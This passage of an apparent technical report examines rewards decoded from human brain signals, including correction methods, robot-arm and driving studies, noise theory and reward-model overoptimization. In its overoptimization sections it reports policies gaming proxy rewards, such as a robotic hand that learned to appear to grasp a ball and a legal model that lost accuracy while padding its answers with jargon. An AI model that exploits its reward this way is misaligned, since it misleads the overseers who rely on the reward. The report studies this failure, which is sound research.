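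With a weak decoder, however, combining decoded labels with direct judgments can be worse than ignoring the decoder. An estimate from 100 direct judgments alone has a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. Adding the decoded labels raises it to at least 5.1, because the decoder disagrees with people so often that its average error is hard to measure. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a later version of the method, PPI++, which avoids this problem by giving the predictions an adjustable weight. With the best weight here, about 0.29, the standard error falls to 3.7 points. Even an unlimited supply of decoded labels would then make 100 direct judgments only as informative as 114.

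Decoded labels are far more informative if the developer can assume that the error rates are known and the same everywhere, but the developer can't test this assumption using the labels alone. If it holds, 10,000 decoded labels would be as informative about the disapproval rate as roughly 1,250 direct judgments.

The same correction can be applied to a preference loss. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calculates the loss on cheap labels for all pairs. For the pairs that people have judged, it then adds the difference between the loss on the human label and the loss on the cheap one. If people have judged a quarter of the pairs, each disagreement between the human and cheap labels counts four times, because it also represents pairs that nobody has judged.

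Pham and colleagues trained image generators on 1,250 human comparisons and 3,750 comparisons by an AI judge that agreed with people 83 percent of the time. For one of the generators, an automatic preference score was 21.76 with the human comparisons alone, 21.71 with the AI judge's labels added without correction, and 21.91 with the correction. The corrected score was about the same as the 21.88 from 5,000 human comparisons. Human raters preferred the corrected model to the uncorrected one in 54 percent of comparisons that were not ties, and preferred the model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to the corrected one by the same margin.

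The gain was smaller with less accurate judges. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used judges that agreed with the target labels 63 to 67 percent of the time, roughly as accurate as the preference decoders described earlier. On a summarization task with 20 percent target labels, the correction raised the win rate against reference summaries from 71.8 to 74.6 percent. Training on target labels alone reached 81.6 percent, so the correction closed a little over a quarter of the gap. The target labels in this task came from another language model standing in for people. Neither study used a decoder of human reactions.

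The directly judged sample must represent the behavior that the decoded labels cover. If people judged only early, clumsy behavior, the sample would not show the decoder's errors on later behavior. Xia and colleagues address this by giving more weight to judged pairs that resemble the pairs the AI judge labeled. This helped a little in the summarization task, but weighting cannot correct for behavior that is missing from the sample. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related correction for cases where the preference model is wrong.

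The decoder also must not train on the judgments that will later correct it. It could memorize them, and the measured difference between its labels and people's judgments would then be close to zero even if it misread everything else. Pham and colleagues saw a version of this, with the correction helping least when a model labeled its own training data. A developer with 500 direct judgments therefore has to decide how many to use for training the decoder and how many to keep for checking it.

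## What policies trained on decoded rewards have achieved

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 used brain signals to train policies in simulation. Three trained a robot arm, two with EEG and one with fNIRS, and the fourth trained a car with EEG. In each study, the policy did better with the brain signal than without it in at least some settings. All four used existing recordings, so nobody watched the policies as they learned.

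Kim and colleagues, whose group ran both EEG arm studies, conclude that a moderately accurate decoder can train an arm about as well as a detailed hand-written reward, and that better-than-chance accuracy is often enough. There is a sound theoretical reason to expect weak decoders to work. But if the improvement came from something other than the brain signal, a weak decoder would also seem to be enough.

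### Two arm studies, one set of recordings

In the July 2025 study, a simulated arm had to pick up a red can and carry it to a marked spot without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or a piece of bread. The sparse reward credited only success and penalized collisions. The dense reward also credited staying close to a precomputed ideal path. The third reward added a decoded EEG reward to the sparse one. The EEG came from public recordings of 12 people, and each person's decoder was trained on data from the other 11. Kim and colleagues trained five policies per person for 150,000 steps each. The table shows averages and standard deviations for the last third of training.

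| Reward | Success rate | Path efficiency | Deviation from ideal path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.60 ± 0.29 | 0.52 ± 0.17 |
| Sparse plus decoded EEG | 0.39 ± 0.39 | 0.59 ± 0.21 | 0.45 ± 0.10 |
| Dense | 0.54 ± 0.45 | 0.74 ± 0.24 | 0.43 ± 0.07 |

The arm never succeeded with the sparse reward alone, so 0.39 is a large gain. It is less clear that the EEG reward matched the dense one. The dense reward doesn't depend on anyone's EEG, so its average may come from only five independent runs. In that case its standard error would be about 0.20, more than the 0.15 gap between the two.

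The EEG-trained arm's route was also no more direct than the sparse-reward arm's. Kim and colleagues attribute this to people preferring a robot to keep well clear of obstacles, even if its path is longer. The EEG can't have reflected that preference, because the people recorded never saw the arm or the obstacles.

In November 2025, Kim and colleagues trained an arm on a similar task for 250,000 steps and varied the weight of the decoded reward.

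| Weight of decoded reward | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

The best result, 0.37 at a weight of 0.3, is 0.15 above the result without feedback, but the standard deviations are about 0.4. With that much spread, a study would need roughly 120 independent runs per setting for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.15. This weight was also the best of five, which makes a lucky result more likely. Kim and colleagues suggest that the arm became more cautious at a weight of 0.5, because it had the fewest collisions at that weight, but the collision counts vary far too much to support this.

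The two studies got conflicting results on how heavily to weight the feedback. In the July study, the highest weight tested, 0.7, gave the best returns, and 0.1 gave limited progress. In the November study, 0.5 did worse than no feedback. The studies used different reward formulas ($1-p$ and $0.5-p$) and training lengths, which could explain the conflict, but it could also be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues then used the weight of 0.3 with all 12 people's decoders, and policies learned faster with nearly all of them. These 12 comparisons are not independent if they share one set of sparse-reward runs as their baseline, because a few unlucky runs in that set would make every decoder look better than it is.

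### What the people in the recordings saw

The recordings come from *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials* (Ehrlich and Cheng, 2018). A square appeared to the left, to the right or at the top of a screen, and the participant pressed the matching arrow key. A small humanoid robot in front of the screen then turned its head toward the square or, in error trials, away from it. In a second version of the task, a cursor moved instead of the robot's head. The program inserted errors at random, at a rate of 20 percent in half the blocks and 50 percent in the others. Each participant completed 500 trials of each version.

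Decoders trained and tested on the same person correctly classified 69.0 percent of the robot trials and 90.6 percent of the cursor trials. Ehrlich and Cheng advise against using a decoder on a new task without recalibrating it, even though their two tasks differed only in whether a robot or a cursor moved.

Kim and colleagues report accuracies of 70 to 90 percent for most people, although their decoders had no training data from the person tested. Their use of two-second windows may explain part of this. About a third of a second after the robot began to turn, a frame appeared around the square, green for a correct turn and red for an error. The windows include the brain's response to that frame, so the decoder could have learned to tell red from green. A real kitchen or factory would have no such frame. Ehrlich and Cheng used only the first 600 milliseconds, which contain much less of the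 response to the frame.

### How a head turn became feedback on an arm

To use these recordings as feedback, the training program had to select one for each of the arm's actions. Neither study explains how it did this, although the meaning of the results depends on it. The July paper says only that the program fed "time-aligned" recordings to the decoder, and the November paper says only that it streamed them in sequence. Kim's master's thesis on the July experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), gives no further detail.

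A coded rule may have determined whether each action was right or wrong. For instance, if the arm moved toward an obstacle, the program would pick a recording from an error trial, and otherwise one from a correct trial. Suppose the decoder's average error probability $p$ is 0.65 for error recordings and 0.35 for correct ones. With a reward of $1-p$, the arm would receive 0.35 on average for an action that is wrong under the rule and 0.65 for one that is right. The reward would be a noisy copy of the rule. The experiment would then show that the training method tolerates this much noise, but the human judgment in it would come from the programmer.

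The other possibility is that the program played the recordings in order, whatever the arm did. The reward would then be unrelated to the arm's actions, but it could still affect learning, for example by changing how much the arm explores. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that researchers have used uninformative rewards for this purpose.

The rise from 0.00 to 0.39 in July is hard to explain without some link between recordings and actions. The November results look more like those of an unrelated reward, with small, uneven gains at low weights and a loss at the highest. Two inexpensive reruns would settle whether there was a link, one using the coded rule directly, if there was one, and the other using shuffled recordings.

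Under either procedure, the experiments can't show the drift that an improving policy causes. The recorded error rate stayed at 20 or 50 percent however good the arm became, and the reactions didn't weaken as they might when the remaining mistakes are subtle or the watcher is bored. Replay also hides how long live feedback would take. Each trial in the original experiment took about three seconds, so one person would need 125 hours to react to the 150,000 steps used to train each policy. If the program replayed one person's 500 robot trials, it would have used each about 300 times.

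An earlier experiment did have people watch the robot they were training. In *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training*, Vukelić, Bui and colleagues (2023) asked six people to judge a simulated arm as it moved a block toward a target. Three gave feedback through EEG and three by pressing a key. A model learned from this feedback and then guided the arm's early exploration. The EEG version sped up learning significantly and did about as well as the key presses, though three people per group is too few to show that the two are equal.

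Even in the arm experiment, participants had little to judge. A search program calculated the best direction for each move, a green arrow on the screen showed it, and a move counted as correct if it followed the arrow, so participants only had to notice a mismatch. The result is still better evidence than the replay studies that the chain from human judgment to trained policy works, because the brain signals were reactions to the arm's own moves.

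### The same fNIRS signal in three places

*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* used a stronger comparison. A simulated robot learned by trial and error to pick up a cube and put it down at a target. During training, the researchers also gave it recorded moves from the earlier fNIRS dataset. A decoder graded each move from the brain activity of the 21 people who had watched or steered those moves. The baseline robot received the same moves without the grades, which matters because good moves can teach a robot something even without a brain signal.

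The learning method estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action, meaning the total reward that should follow it. It trains this estimate toward a target,

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the current step and $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of the next one. The researchers used the decoder's grade to change the target $y$, the reward $r$, or the priority that determines how often the robot relearns from a stored move. They averaged five runs for each version.

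Changing the value target helped most, and changing the value target, priority and reward together worked about equally well. Changing only the priority gave a small but fairly consistent gain, and changing only the reward made almost no difference. The paper describes the reward result as consistent with Kim and colleagues' July study, but in that study the decoded reward raised success from 0.00 to 0.39.

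Adjusting the value target $y$ probably worked better than adjusting the reward $r$ because the adjustment was larger. The researchers scaled each adjustment to the typical size of the quantity they were changing, and a value is usually much larger than a single reward because it sums rewards over many steps. Adding a number to $r$ adds the same number to $y$, so a larger adjustment to the reward might have worked as well. The experiment therefore doesn't show that decoded feedback is unsuitable as a reward.

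The researchers also reversed a share of the decoder's grades. As that share grew, the version that changed the value target lost more of its gain over the baseline, while the version that changed the reward performed the same. This is the most direct evidence in the four studies that the decoder's information helped the policy.

Some of the benefit may come simply from changing the value targets, whether or not the grades are informative. When there are only two grades, reversing half of them at random removes all their information. Yet with the watching and pooled recordings, performance at that level of reversal fell only to that of the three-grade decoder, which still beat the baseline in most conditions.

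The decoder had an F1 of 0.67 to 0.72 with two grades and 0.47 to 0.50 with three. These scores are close to those of the earlier decoders when tested on people whose data they had trained on, and the two-grade scores are well above 0.54, the earlier decoders' best score for unseen people. The researchers trained the decoder on all available participants and then used recordings from the same dataset to train the robot. If the two sets of recordings overlapped, the decoder may have graded the robot's moves more accurately than its F1 suggests.

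In this experiment, the brain signal sped up the learning of a task that already had a clear reward, but only early in training. It helped most when the recorded moves came at the very start, somewhat once the robot succeeded 20 percent of the time, and not at all after that.

The labels came from near-optimal play, and the researchers caution that participants may not have agreed with them. While recording people who watched the controller play, the researchers made it play badly about half the time, so they already had the correct label for every move. Training another robot on those labels would show how much the decoder's mistakes hurt performance.

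### Predicting a driver's brain response from the road

*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* avoids needing a brain recording at every step. Drivers in a virtual-reality simulator followed a car that braked without warning every four to seven seconds. The researchers recorded the P300, a brain response that was larger when drivers had to brake themselves than when an automatic system braked for them. They analyzed data from 20 of the 32 people recruited, after excluding those who felt motion sick or weren't engaged enough in the task.

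They split the braking events into those with strong and weak responses, choosing a threshold of 1.7 microvolts so that half fell on each side. A small neural network then learned to predict from images of the road whether an event would produce a strong or weak response, and it was right 82 percent of the time. The network is a reward model, as this report uses the term, because it scores situations that no driver has seen.

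During training, the policy lost up to one point per step, in proportion to the predicted probability of a strong response. It also lost 100 points for a collision and one point for each step when it was nearly stopped, and it earned a reward for keeping a good following distance. The researchers trained five policies with each method and tested them in a different simulated town. The driving score, out of 100, combines the distance completed with a penalty for collisions.

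| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Starting from a copy of human driving | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| Learning from human interventions | 44 ± 29 | 31 ± 30 |
| Explicit limit on collisions | 35 ± 34 | 32 ± 22 |
| Preference reward model | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The preference reward model was trained on 2,000 pairs of two-second clips, which three people compared in about 10 hours. The predicted brain response scored higher than the preference model in both scenarios, but the evidence for an advantage is weak. If the spreads describe variation among the five policies, its leads of 13 points in emergency braking and 8 points in left turns are each only about 0.6 standard errors. Its lead over ordinary reinforcement learning in emergency braking is 63 points, or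 about 3.9 standard errors, and is unlikely to be chance. In left turns, that lead is 12 points, or about 1.3 standard errors.

Ordinary reinforcement learning did badly in emergency braking, and every other method did better, including several that used no brain signal. This suggests that the basic reward was a poor guide there and that many kinds of extra information would have helped.

A simple hazard detector might well have helped as much. The predictor receives only the view of the road as input, and the drivers were responding to a car that suddenly braked in front of them, so its output could mostly reflect how close that car was and how quickly the gap was closing. The simulator can calculate this as the time to collision, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the difference in speed. The study's policy network already learns to predict this number as a side task. A penalty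 that grew as the time to collision fell would need no EEG, but the paper does not report testing one.

The brain response plausibly adds something, because drivers may respond more strongly to events that are surprising or hard to handle, even at the same distance. To test this, researchers could train the predictor on time to collision instead and compare the resulting policies. They could also shuffle the strong and weak labels among braking events. A predictor trained on shuffled labels would give nearly every image a probability of about 0.5, so a policy trained with it would show how much of the benefit comes from penalizing every step.

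The drivers in this experiment were reacting to another car while they drove. They never saw the policy drive, so a strong response does not show disapproval of its driving. The penalty trains the policy to avoid situations that demand a driver's attention, which only partly overlaps with what passengers want.

### Why a weak decoder can be enough

With a fixed penalty for each flag, the average gap in reward between good and bad actions is proportional to

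$$J = s + c - 1,$$

where $s$ is the decoder's sensitivity and $c$ its specificity. This is the same quantity that set each person's weight in a pooled reward, and statisticians call it Youden's index. If $J$ is positive, a policy that averages over enough attempts will come to favor good actions.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the consequences for language models that learn from pass-or-fail checks, such as tests of a program. Their analysis covers a method that generates several answers to the same problem, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer and $\eta$ sets the learning speed, then

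$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

When $J$ is above 0, wrong answers die out. When $J$ is 0, the policy drifts with no overall direction, and when $J$ is below 0, wrong answers take over. As long as $J$ stays positive, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

Accuracy is a poor guide to $J$, as Ehrlich and Cheng's decoders show.

| Decoder trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | $J$ |
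|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Robot | 69.0% | 66.1% | 70.6% | 0.37 |
| Cursor | Robot | 68.3% | 34.9% | 86.4% | 0.21 |
| Robot | Cursor | 73.1% | 70.3% | 74.7% | 0.45 |
| Cursor | Cursor | 90.6% | 87.3% | 92.2% | 0.80 |

The two decoders tested on the robot have nearly the same accuracy, but one provides little more than half the signal of the other. About a third of the trials were errors, so a decoder that never flagged an error would be right about two thirds of the time, with a $J$ of 0. A decoder with 70 percent accuracy on these recordings could therefore be useful or nearly useless.

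The formula also shows how much a weak decoder slows learning. With the robot decoder's rates, learning would run at 37 percent of the speed possible with perfect feedback when half of all actions are wrong, and at about 17 percent when only 5 percent are wrong. Robot arms use different learning methods, so these numbers are only illustrative.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter language model to write Python programs and corrupting its rewards at random. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. But real training stops after a limited time, so slower learning usually means a worse policy. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report the scores in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies. The model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With $J$ at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most mistakes were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most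 were approvals of wrong ones.

Other language models have learned from even noisier rewards. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a set of mathematics problems, even though the rewards for 40 percent of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards it reached 75.9 percent. A Llama model of similar size collapsed with only 30 percent reversed. At that noise level $J$ is 0.4, and the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse, so the starting model evidently matters as well as the reward.

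The theory makes two further assumptions that matter for decoders. The policy has to act well at least occasionally, because a reward can't reinforce behavior that never occurs, and the reward's errors have to be random among good actions and among bad ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested what happens when errors aren't random by training models from three families on programming tests that let some faulty programs pass. The tests still separated good programs from bad on average, and faulty programs did not become more common. But close to half of the wrongly given rewards went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated on particular tasks.

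A policy can likewise learn the wrong preference from a decoder whose $J$ is well above zero, as in the example of quick and slow cup placements. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger do much more harm. Adding random noise to a decoder, as the fNIRS study did, tests only the less harmful kind of error.

### Improvement without any signal

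If $J$ is 0, the reward contains no information about what is right, and the theory predicts no systematic improvement. Some language models have improved anyway. Gupta and Joshi recount that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of mathematics problems by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A researcher who saw only the gain from random rewards might have concluded that those rewards were quite good.

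The effect depends heavily on the model and the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards did little for a Llama model and eventually made it worse. It attributes much of Qwen's improvement to test questions that had leaked into the model's earlier training data. Gupta and Joshi report that when given the first 60 percent of each problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6 percent of the problems word for word, while a Llama model could complete 3.8 percent.

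*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation. Accuracy rose only slightly on a different set of problems, which the model showed no sign of having memorized. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that it had only learned to present its answers in the expected format. Some researchers instead credit the training method, which limits the size of each update and so may favor what the model already does most often. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that this effect is too small to explain the gains. It proposes that more accurate models are more likely to improve because they produce fewer wrong answers that a random reward could reinforce.

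Leaked questions can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two versions of the same language model on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. One version came from the end of general training, and the other from slightly later, after training on more task-focused material had begun. With one set of answers, the later version gained an average of 13.7 points and the earlier version 2.9. With the other set, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. Since both versions had the same answers and rewards, the difference must come from what the models could already do.

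The instructions in the prompt mattered too. When Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems. When they replaced the instruction as well, no run scored above 23 percent. With the instruction in place, training seems to have brought out a skill that the model already had.

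These results also show that a few runs can be misleading. With one set of answers, the later version's 16 runs gained an average of 4.5 points, but nearly all of that came from the best run, which rose from 13.5 to 80.0 percent. The other 15 gained an average of about 0.4 points. A study with five runs per setting, as in all four brain-signal studies, could easily include such a run in one setting and miss it in another.

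The explanation for language models, that random rewards bring out hidden skills, doesn't carry over directly to an untrained robot arm, which has none. But an uninformative reward can change how the arm explores, and a constant one can lead it to prolong episodes or end them early. Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies of noisy rewards include a version with random rewards, and the same comparison would suit studies of decoded rewards.

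Kim and colleagues could use their existing data to test whether the decoded signal is what trains the arm. If it is, policies should do better with decoders that have a higher $J$, and decoders with a $J$ near 0 should barely help. They report that higher accuracy generally went with higher returns, which suggests that the recordings did contribute. They also report that the benefit was much the same for people with weak decoders, which they interpret as a sign of robustness. The closer those decoders were to chance, the harder it is to attribute that benefit to the decoded signal.

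## Overoptimization of decoders and reward models

Random errors in a reward average out when a policy repeats the same behavior. But optimization also chooses between behaviors, and it favors those whose rewards are too high. Suppose a language model writes 100 answers to a question, and a reward model scores each one as its true quality plus an unrelated error. Quality and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors average zero across all possible answers. The highest-scoring answer beats the average score by 3.5 points but the average quality by only 1.8, so half of its lead is error. Choosing the best of 10,000 answers raises these leads to 5.4 and 2.7.

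This wastes half the effort, but quality still rises with the score. Quality can fall when the error depends on something the policy can push beyond the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. The policy's answers then get longer and worse while their scores rise. This is overoptimization, an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

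### Experiments with a gold reward model

Tracking overoptimization with people is expensive because they would have to judge new behavior throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

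They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The divergence is the average, over the new policy's answers $y$, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each answer has become. If the new policy gives only half of the old answers, each twice as often as before, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

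The researchers optimized in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one, which gives a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. The table uses invented coefficients.

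| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.1$ |
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta = 2$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} = 7.4$ |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 | 55 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 16 | 403 |

In this example, best-of-n peaks at about 147 answers and would lose its whole gain only at 24 million. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n in the real experiments too, so the same divergence can mean very different amounts of optimization.

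Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several, but they tested the best-of-n formula on new data. They chose it using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, meaning they degraded less under optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Many decoded datasets are smaller than that, though the threshold may differ in other tasks.

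Retraining the reward model on fresh labels delays the decline. If a developer retrains it at $k$ evenly spaced points and the coefficients stay the same, the formula for reinforcement learning gains a term, $\beta d \log k$, so each doubling of $k$ adds the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

### How much optimization the labels support

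Gao and colleagues could not find a clear formula for how the peak depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence limit of $K$, they find that the achievable gain in gold reward is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

The formula comes from a selection problem in which each possible answer has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution, and the comparisons carry information only about the answers in them. A policy can do no better than pick the best of those answers, and the highest of $m$ normal draws grows only as fast as $\sqrt{\log m}$. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the achievable gain by about 41 percent. The divergence limit should also double, because a lower limit would waste information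 in the labels and a higher one would risk overoptimization.

To test this, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold reward. Growth proportional to $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the data barely distinguish the two. The data do clearly rule out growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$.

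The pattern held when random noise changed 33.6 percent of the labels, which is close to the error rate of some preference decoders. But this noise followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so, unlike a decoder's errors, it mostly affected close comparisons. The researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work.

Overoptimization also occurs with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on scores from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and fell about 3 points by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points.

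In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's proxy reward rose while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. Training turned 141 right answers wrong and corrected only 4 wrong ones. The answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, which made them look more like a lawyer's work.

### The two gaps in a decoded reward

In a chain with a decoder, the reward model can differ from the decoder, and the decoder can differ from the person. The gold-model experiments measure only the gap between the reward model and the gold model, because the gold model supplies the labels, as a decoder would, and also serves as the truth. Gao and colleagues say this design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

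A variation on the opening example shows what the design can miss. Suppose people's judgments of different behaviors have a variance of 1, and the decoder and reward model each add an independent error with a variance of 0.5. Training then selects behavior with a predicted reward 4 points above average. The table gives the expected values for that behavior, also measured from the average.

| | Reward model's prediction | Decoder's output | Person's judgment |
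|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect reward model | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Reward model that copies the decoder exactly | 4 | 4 | 2.7 |

In the first row, a researcher who treated the decoder as the gold standard would find a shortfall of 1 point when the real one is 2. In the second row, the researcher would find no shortfall, although the prediction is still 1.3 points too high. Adding decoded labels or using a larger reward model can close only the gap between the reward model and the decoder. Retraining the reward model on fresh labels has the same limit unless the developer also recalibrates the decoder.

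A developer needs three measurements of the trained policy to tell the gaps apart: the predicted reward, the decoder's output when people watch the new behavior, and those people's direct answers about it. If the predicted reward rises but the decoder's output doesn't, the error is in the reward model. If the decoder's output rises but people's direct answers don't improve, the error is in the decoder or the signal. Direct answers can also be wrong, because people can be fooled. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

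### Rare, extreme errors

Developers usually add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the policy close to its starting point, where the reward model should be more reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size.

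In the proof, the policy behaves as before almost all the time and occasionally does something with an enormous, mistaken reward. The average reward rises by 10 if the policy produces behavior with a reward of at least 1,000 one time in a hundred, or at least a million one time in 100,000. The resulting divergence depends on how common such behavior was at the start.

| Initial chance of a reward above $t$ | Divergence cost, $t = 1{,}000$ | Divergence cost, $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
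|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail, $1/t^3$ | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| Light tail, $e^{-t}$ | 9.9 | 10.0 |

When the errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can get the same reward with almost no divergence by seeking rarer and larger errors. A KL penalty hardly discourages this, and the policy's true quality need not improve. When the errors are light-tailed, gaining reward this way still takes substantial divergence. If light-tailed errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty improves true quality without limit.

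Kwa and colleagues tested two language reward models and found rewards consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models overrated. Using the best example 1 percent of the time would have required 13.35 units of divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

A decoder's output may be less well behaved. Rewards such as $1-p$ and $0.5-p$ are bounded, so they cannot produce this failure, but the log-likelihood ratio is unbounded unless the developer caps it. Raw physiological measurements could have heavy tails, because a loose electrode or a clenched jaw can produce a value far outside the normal range. Clipping extreme values is an easy remedy when they are artifacts, but a bad one when they are real, as with a trading program whose rare large losses matter most.

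Overoptimization can also occur when errors are light-tailed. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured probably occurred because the errors depended on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example of a proxy that is right on average at every level of quality but is noisy only for mediocre behavior. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre behavior that the proxy overrates by chance, so strong optimization ends with quality no better than average. A decoder that decodes strong reactions well and lukewarm ones poorly would have the same weakness, even if it were not biased toward approval or disapproval.

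### What KL penalties and ensembles can fix

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show how an error in the reward passes through a KL penalty. If $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, the best policy for reward $r$ is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

If the reward model overrates an answer by $\delta$, the answer's weight in the policy grows by a factor of $e^{\delta/\lambda}$. For an error of 1 point, this factor is 2.7 when $\lambda$ is 1 and 55 when $\lambda$ is 0.25. A stronger penalty (larger $\lambda$) limits the damage, but it also limits real improvements, because the same formula applies to deserved and undeserved reward.

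In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. At any given divergence, the gold reward was no higher with the penalty than without it. A low divergence doesn't guarantee safety either, because a small, targeted change can alter behavior a lot. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on a set of 84 questions fell from 50 to 33 percent between steps 15 and 45 of training, when the logged divergence was only about 0.007.

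An ensemble of reward models targets the errors more directly. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five models on the same labels from different random starting points. They scored each response by the models' average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n selection, the last two methods removed overoptimization, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, those two methods also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to avoid overoptimization, which noticeably reduced performance.

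These results are less reassuring for decoded rewards than they look, because Coste and colleagues added only random label errors and judged the policies with a gold model, so they did not test systematic errors in the labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human preferences and found errors that all members of an ensemble shared. In one task, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data contained lists, but after optimization against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. In another task, summaries doubled in length.

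The models agreed because they had learned similar associations and extended them in the same way to unfamiliar text. Ensembles of separately pretrained models did better than ensembles whose models shared pretraining. For summaries, the best-of-n win rate over the starting policy was 90.0 percent for ensembles with separate pretraining, 87.3 percent for those with shared pretraining and 85.3 percent for a single model. But separate pretraining did not remove the shared errors.

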